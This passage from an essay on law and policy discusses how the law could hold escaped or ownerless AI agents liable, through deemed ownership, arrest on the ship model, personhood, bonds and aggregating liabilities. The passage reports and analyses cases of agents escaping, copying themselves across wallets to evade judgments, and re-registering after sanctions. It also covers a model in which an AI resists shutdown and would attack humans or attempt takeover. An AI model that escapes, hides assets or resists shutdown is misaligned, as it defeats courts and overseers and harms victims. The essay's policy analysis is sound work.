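The law was largely a precaution. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had won with that argument, but described Air Canada's attempt. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket for travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterward. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

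AB 316 does not make anyone the owner of an agent or impose automatic liability. A victim must still prove a case against a particular defendant, who can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and who else was at fault. Business groups had feared that the original bill would exclude such evidence, but a late amendment made clear that defendants could present it.

These remaining defences could matter a lot with autonomous agents. Under AB 316, a launcher whose agent escaped and emptied a stranger's bank account could not argue that the agent had acted on its own, but could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the escape. With a sympathetic jury, that may have much the same effect. The argument should get weaker as escapes become better known. AB 316 also doesn't cover hosts that only rent out computers, since they have probably not developed, modified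 or used the AI.

The law is most useful against a launcher who is easy to find and has money. It would stop that launcher from using an agent's independence as an excuse, which would remove one possible reason to make agents independent.

### Foreign launchers and agents nobody can find

A deemed-ownership rule works best inside one country. Suppose an agent defrauds people in California, the person who launched it lives in a second country, and its server is in a third. A California court could hold that person liable, but collecting the money would depend on courts in the second country, and switching off the server would depend on the third.

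A treaty modelled on the space convention could make each country pay for harm caused by agents launched from its territory. This would give governments a strong reason to identify launchers, but also a strong reason not to sign, because the cost could be enormous and a country could rarely prove where an anonymous agent was launched. An agreement to enforce each other's shutdown orders seems more realistic, and would be enough for agents that depend on large cloud companies.

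Even without a treaty, a country could require its own banks, hosting companies and payment companies to refuse foreign agents that have no insured owner, though that would not compensate people the agents had already harmed.

How much the rule achieves also depends on whether officials can find the launcher, the agent, or neither. If they can find only the launcher, victims may get compensation, and other launchers will see that releasing an agent does not end their responsibility. But the agent will keep running, and its new legal owner will be no more able to stop it than anyone else. If officials can find only the agent, the host can switch the agent off or a finder can take it over. If they can find neither, naming an owner changes nothing in practice. Anyone with an internet connection could still use the Tornado Cash contracts throughout the sanctions.

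The hardest case is an agent that does business openly through a crypto wallet when no one knows where it is or who launched it. Victims can see the money in the wallet but have no person to sue, so any compensation would have to come from the agent itself.

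## Proposals to make ownerless agents answerable in their own name

Shipping law lets victims collect money even when they cannot find the ship's owner. If a ship whose owner is hidden behind foreign shell companies damages a harbour, the harbour's operator can sue the ship itself. Officials arrest the ship in port, and if no owner comes to defend it, the court sells it or its cargo to pay the claim.

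Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind want courts to be able to treat an ownerless AI agent in a similar way. Victims would sue the agent by name, and the court could take its money or "arrest" its software. The law would make this possible by giving the agent a limited form of personhood, which would not require it to be conscious. Leibo and colleagues see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate, so an agent might be able to sign contracts and answer lawsuits but not vote.

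### When there is no owner or guardian

A simpler rule would require every agent to have a human owner or guardian. An owner can sell or destroy the agent and is responsible for it as property. A guardian manages the agent's affairs for its benefit, much as human guardians act for the Whanganui River, which New Zealand made a legal person in 2017.

Leibo and colleagues argue that relying on an owner or a guardian fails when there is no human to fill the role. An owner can die, and a guardian can disappear. Even an owner who is easy to find may avoid paying by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. Leibo and colleagues expect agents with no identifiable sponsor to become common, so they want a default status for the agent itself.

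The law needs a way to handle these cases, but it doesn't have to make the agent a legal person. Courts already appoint guardians for orphaned children and administrators for estates that nobody claims. A court could also appoint an administrator for the dead woman's newsletter, and the administrator could ask the hosting company for access. If nobody could get into the agent or its wallet, the administrator would be powerless, but a judgment against the agent would be just as hard to enforce.

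The comparison with ships also gives less support to personhood than it seems to. When nobody defends an arrested ship, the court sells it to a new owner. An agent sold to a person in the same way would no longer be ownerless. American courts also hear cases against things that nobody considers persons. In 2020 federal prosecutors brought *United States v. 113 Virtual Currency Accounts* to recover money that North Korean hackers had allegedly stolen. A government can therefore bring a case against an agent's money without making the agent a person. Personhood would add rights for the agent, such as the right to make binding contracts and to sue people who cheat it.

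### What makes a sanction work on software

Unlike an AI agent, a ship has to enter a port eventually and cannot copy itself. For a court's penalty to change an agent's behaviour, the agent must have assets the court can seize, an identity that lasts long enough for the penalty to reach the right agent, and goals that losing those assets would set back. An agent that copies itself can undermine all three conditions.

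Suppose an agent has $100,000 in one bank account and loses a lawsuit for $60,000. The court can take the full $60,000. But Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the agent has made nine copies of itself and divided the money equally among ten independent wallets. The defendant then has only $10,000. The victim could sue to recover the remaining $50,000 but would first have to find the other wallets.

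A bond would be safer, because an agent cannot copy a deposit the way it can copy its software. Leibo and colleagues would model the bond on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner gave a slave to do business with.

A sanctioned agent could also copy itself, get new credentials and carry on, as dishonest directors do when they close an indebted company and open another just like it. Leibo and colleagues would counter this by recording which agent created which, so that copies inherit their parent's restrictions. They also consider letting an agent trade only if another party agrees to supervise it and share some of the penalty if it does harm. Companies that provide AI models would check a list of sanctioned agents before serving an agent. But an agent with an open-weight model could start a copy without declaring it, so businesses would have to refuse to deal with any agent with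 no recorded origin.

A court order would also have to cover every copy of the agent, because the agent could copy itself faster than a court could hold a hearing for each copy. A new server can cost $28 a month, while even a simple court case can cost thousands of dollars and take months.

Arbel and colleagues use a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain when such an order makes sense. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if both are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, or hand her savings to Betty before a court can take them, so the law has to punish both.

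Copies that pursue one shared goal are effectively one agent, like twins who cover for each other. Copies doing unrelated jobs for different customers are separate agents, even if they run on the same model, and punishing one for another's fraud would achieve nothing. Arbel and colleagues call sorting agents by their goals "thick" identification. It is difficult because a court cannot see an agent's goals. Their solution relies on human-owned A-corps, which an ownerless agent could not use.

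These proposals offer a useful way to think about escaped copies. A stored copy of a model is inert, like DNA in a test tube. It can do nothing without computing power, so courts should focus on an agent's money and computing power rather than try to delete every file.

Deterrence requires an agent that can learn about a penalty and change its plans. The newsletter's software follows fixed rules, so it would send the next issue whatever a court threatened. Taking its money would still compensate victims, and cutting off its server would still stop it. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changes in legal penalties, but a model's choices there are only weak evidence of what it would do with real money.

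### Many small companies running one model

Lawmakers could require every AI company to hold enough capital to pay its victims. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains why this may not work.

An AI company costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many companies. Suppose the law requires $10,000 of capital for every delivery drone, so a company with 100 drones holds $1 million. If a drone causes a $500,000 accident, the company can pay in full. If the owner puts each drone in its own company, the total capital is still $1 million, but the victim can claim only $10,000. Zucca finds that splitting the business into companies with a few units each still gives most of this protection from liability. A fixed minimum for every company would make splitting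 more expensive, but the victim could still claim only one company's capital.

Many of these companies would also run on the same model, so a single defect could make them all cause harm at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of doing $100,000 of damage. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, and claims will exceed $2 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the accidents come from one defect in the model, the insurer has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million of claims in the other.

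The developer is best placed to prevent such a defect, but Zucca argues that under current rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm. He compares this to securitisation, in which a bank packages its loans and sells them to investors. Banks that do this must keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. Victims of an AI defect are in the investors' position, except that they cannot price the risk. Zucca concludes that an AI developer should bear nearly all the losses that the companies using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe its safety work, it should bear all the harm its defects cause.

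Insurers' capital rules would not solve this. They require enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of years. If a shared defect has a 0.4 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, a company can meet that standard without holding any capital for the disaster, and gains nothing under the rule by preventing it.

Zucca would accept limited liability for AI companies if courts added up the liabilities of companies under common control, and if developers paid for harm from defects and held capital to cover it. Regulators would also have to judge capital rules by the incentives they create, as well as by whether companies stay solvent. For ownerless agents, "common control" would have to include control by copies of one program. With that change, adding up liabilities is probably the best answer to an agent that divides itself to avoid paying, though investigators would still have to find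 the connections between the copies.

### Rights as a reason to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a more ambitious argument for giving AI systems rights. They consider future systems that can do most human work but have goals their makers did not intend. Such a system's owner would want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist. The table shows the payoffs in their model.

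| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI with fines does not help, because it already expects to lose everything. A promise not to delete the AI is unreliable, since people might break it later.

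Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. In their model, each side gains 3 from every trade, and trading can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

This total does not discount future gains. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but sometimes no number is enough. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, all present and future trades are worth about 21,000 if the two sides trade daily, but only about 700 if they trade monthly, in which case attacking would still yield more. The argument is therefore strongest for patient AI systems that trade with people very often. Even then, a side that expects an attack does best to attack too, so Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early to show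 that people intend to cooperate.

Today's ownerless agents are far too weak for this kind of conflict, but part of the reasoning still applies to them. If courts delete every ownerless agent they find, an agent with $100,000 has no reason to come forward, and the threat of a further fine would not deter it. If a court would take $10,000 for an offence and leave the rest, the agent has $90,000 to protect by obeying the law. Legal rights might also persuade a capable agent to move its money from a crypto wallet to a bank, where courts could protect or seize it.

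### Persons that a state cannot dissolve

The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose are similar to those of a company. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon explain that a government creates a corporate person and can dissolve it, whereas it only recognises a human's status as a natural person and cannot take that status away.

Alexander and Simon ask what would follow if a future AI system qualified as a natural person. The criteria they consider include reasoning, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, sentience and the ability to keep promises. They judge that current language models do not qualify.

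Such an AI would plausibly have a right to continue existing, but they argue that the state could still switch it off. Suspending a program while saving its weights and memory is reversible, so it is legally closer to quarantine than to execution. A trusted monitoring system could suspend a dangerous AI immediately. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and a representative chosen in advance could speak for the suspended AI.

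This would work for an ownerless agent on an ordinary server, but not for one with copies on hundreds of unknown machines. Such an agent might also fail the identity test. Alexander and Simon think that test may be easier to apply to a robot whose memory nobody can back up.

Natural personhood for AIs would put people's place in the economy at greater risk than corporate personhood would. A state that regretted recognising an AI-run company could dissolve it and distribute its property. An AI that was a natural person could keep its status and might never die. Alexander and Simon mention, without endorsing, a possible right to the energy it needs, which could leave people paying to keep it running. The state could still tax its property, since property rights are not absolute.

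### What state bans on AI personhood cover

State bans on AI personhood, including those in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, stop a state from treating the software itself as a person. As Markovic pointed out, they do not apply to a company run by AI.

Utah banned AI personhood in 2024 but kept its law on decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). A ban like Utah's would probably block a public scheme in which agents registered in their own names and paid deposits, but not affect Bayern's companies.

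### A shield for the people who launch agents

Making agents liable in their own name could shield the people who launch them. Someone could give an agent $5,000, release it and tell any victims to sue the agent. If it did $1 million of harm, the victims would recover half of one per cent of their losses. Critics raised a similar worry after the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, which the European Commission did not adopt.

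The law could avoid much of this danger by making the agent liable in addition to any responsible human. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who attacks someone. The employee is liable, and Walmart may be too if it encouraged the attack or could easily have prevented it. For ownerless agents, courts could require a proper search for the launcher before hearing a case against the agent alone, and let victims claim any unpaid damages from the launcher if one is found later. The launcher's liability should not be limited to the agent's deposit, so the *peculium* is a poor model in this respect, because it capped the slave owner's liability at the value of the fund.

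### Lawful wealth that serves nobody

An agent can pay its debts and obey every law without benefiting any person. Legal rights would also help it get richer, because they would remove much of the handicap of poor access to banks and courts. In the growth model, that handicap can be enough to stop ownerless agents from gaining on owned ones.

Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems could use their rights to gain power, and would attach duties to those rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to spend money on weapons or political influence. AI systems might also have to report how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much an offence helped the AI gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. But none of these duties limits saving, so an agent that saved steadily could obey them all and still own a slightly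 larger share of the economy every year.

Salib and Goldstein also expect that people would override the rights if AI systems did something terrifying, such as attempting a takeover. But slow, lawful accumulation might never alarm people that much.

People might still earn money by working for AI systems. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She gains by paying a slower accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that half-hour. An AI that was better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason. This is a good argument that some trade could continue, but it does not show that people could live on the wages. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the trade could end if AI systems ran short of something people also need, such as energy.

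Permanent own-name liability would therefore leave the gap in human inclusion in place, though it could limit some of its effects. Victims could receive compensation, and the state would have a named taxpayer. A wealth tax could stop the agents' share from growing, and the government could spend the revenue on people. But the agents would keep the rest, and no human would decide how they used it.

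Making an ownerless agent answerable in its own name only temporarily could be enough. A court could let victims sue the agent while officials looked for its owner, and put an administrator in charge of whatever the officials could reach. If no owner appeared, the court could pay the victims and then sell the agent to a person or transfer it to the state, much as it would sell an unclaimed ship. Permanent rights would make more sense for an agent so powerful that trying to seize it was more dangerous than trading with it.
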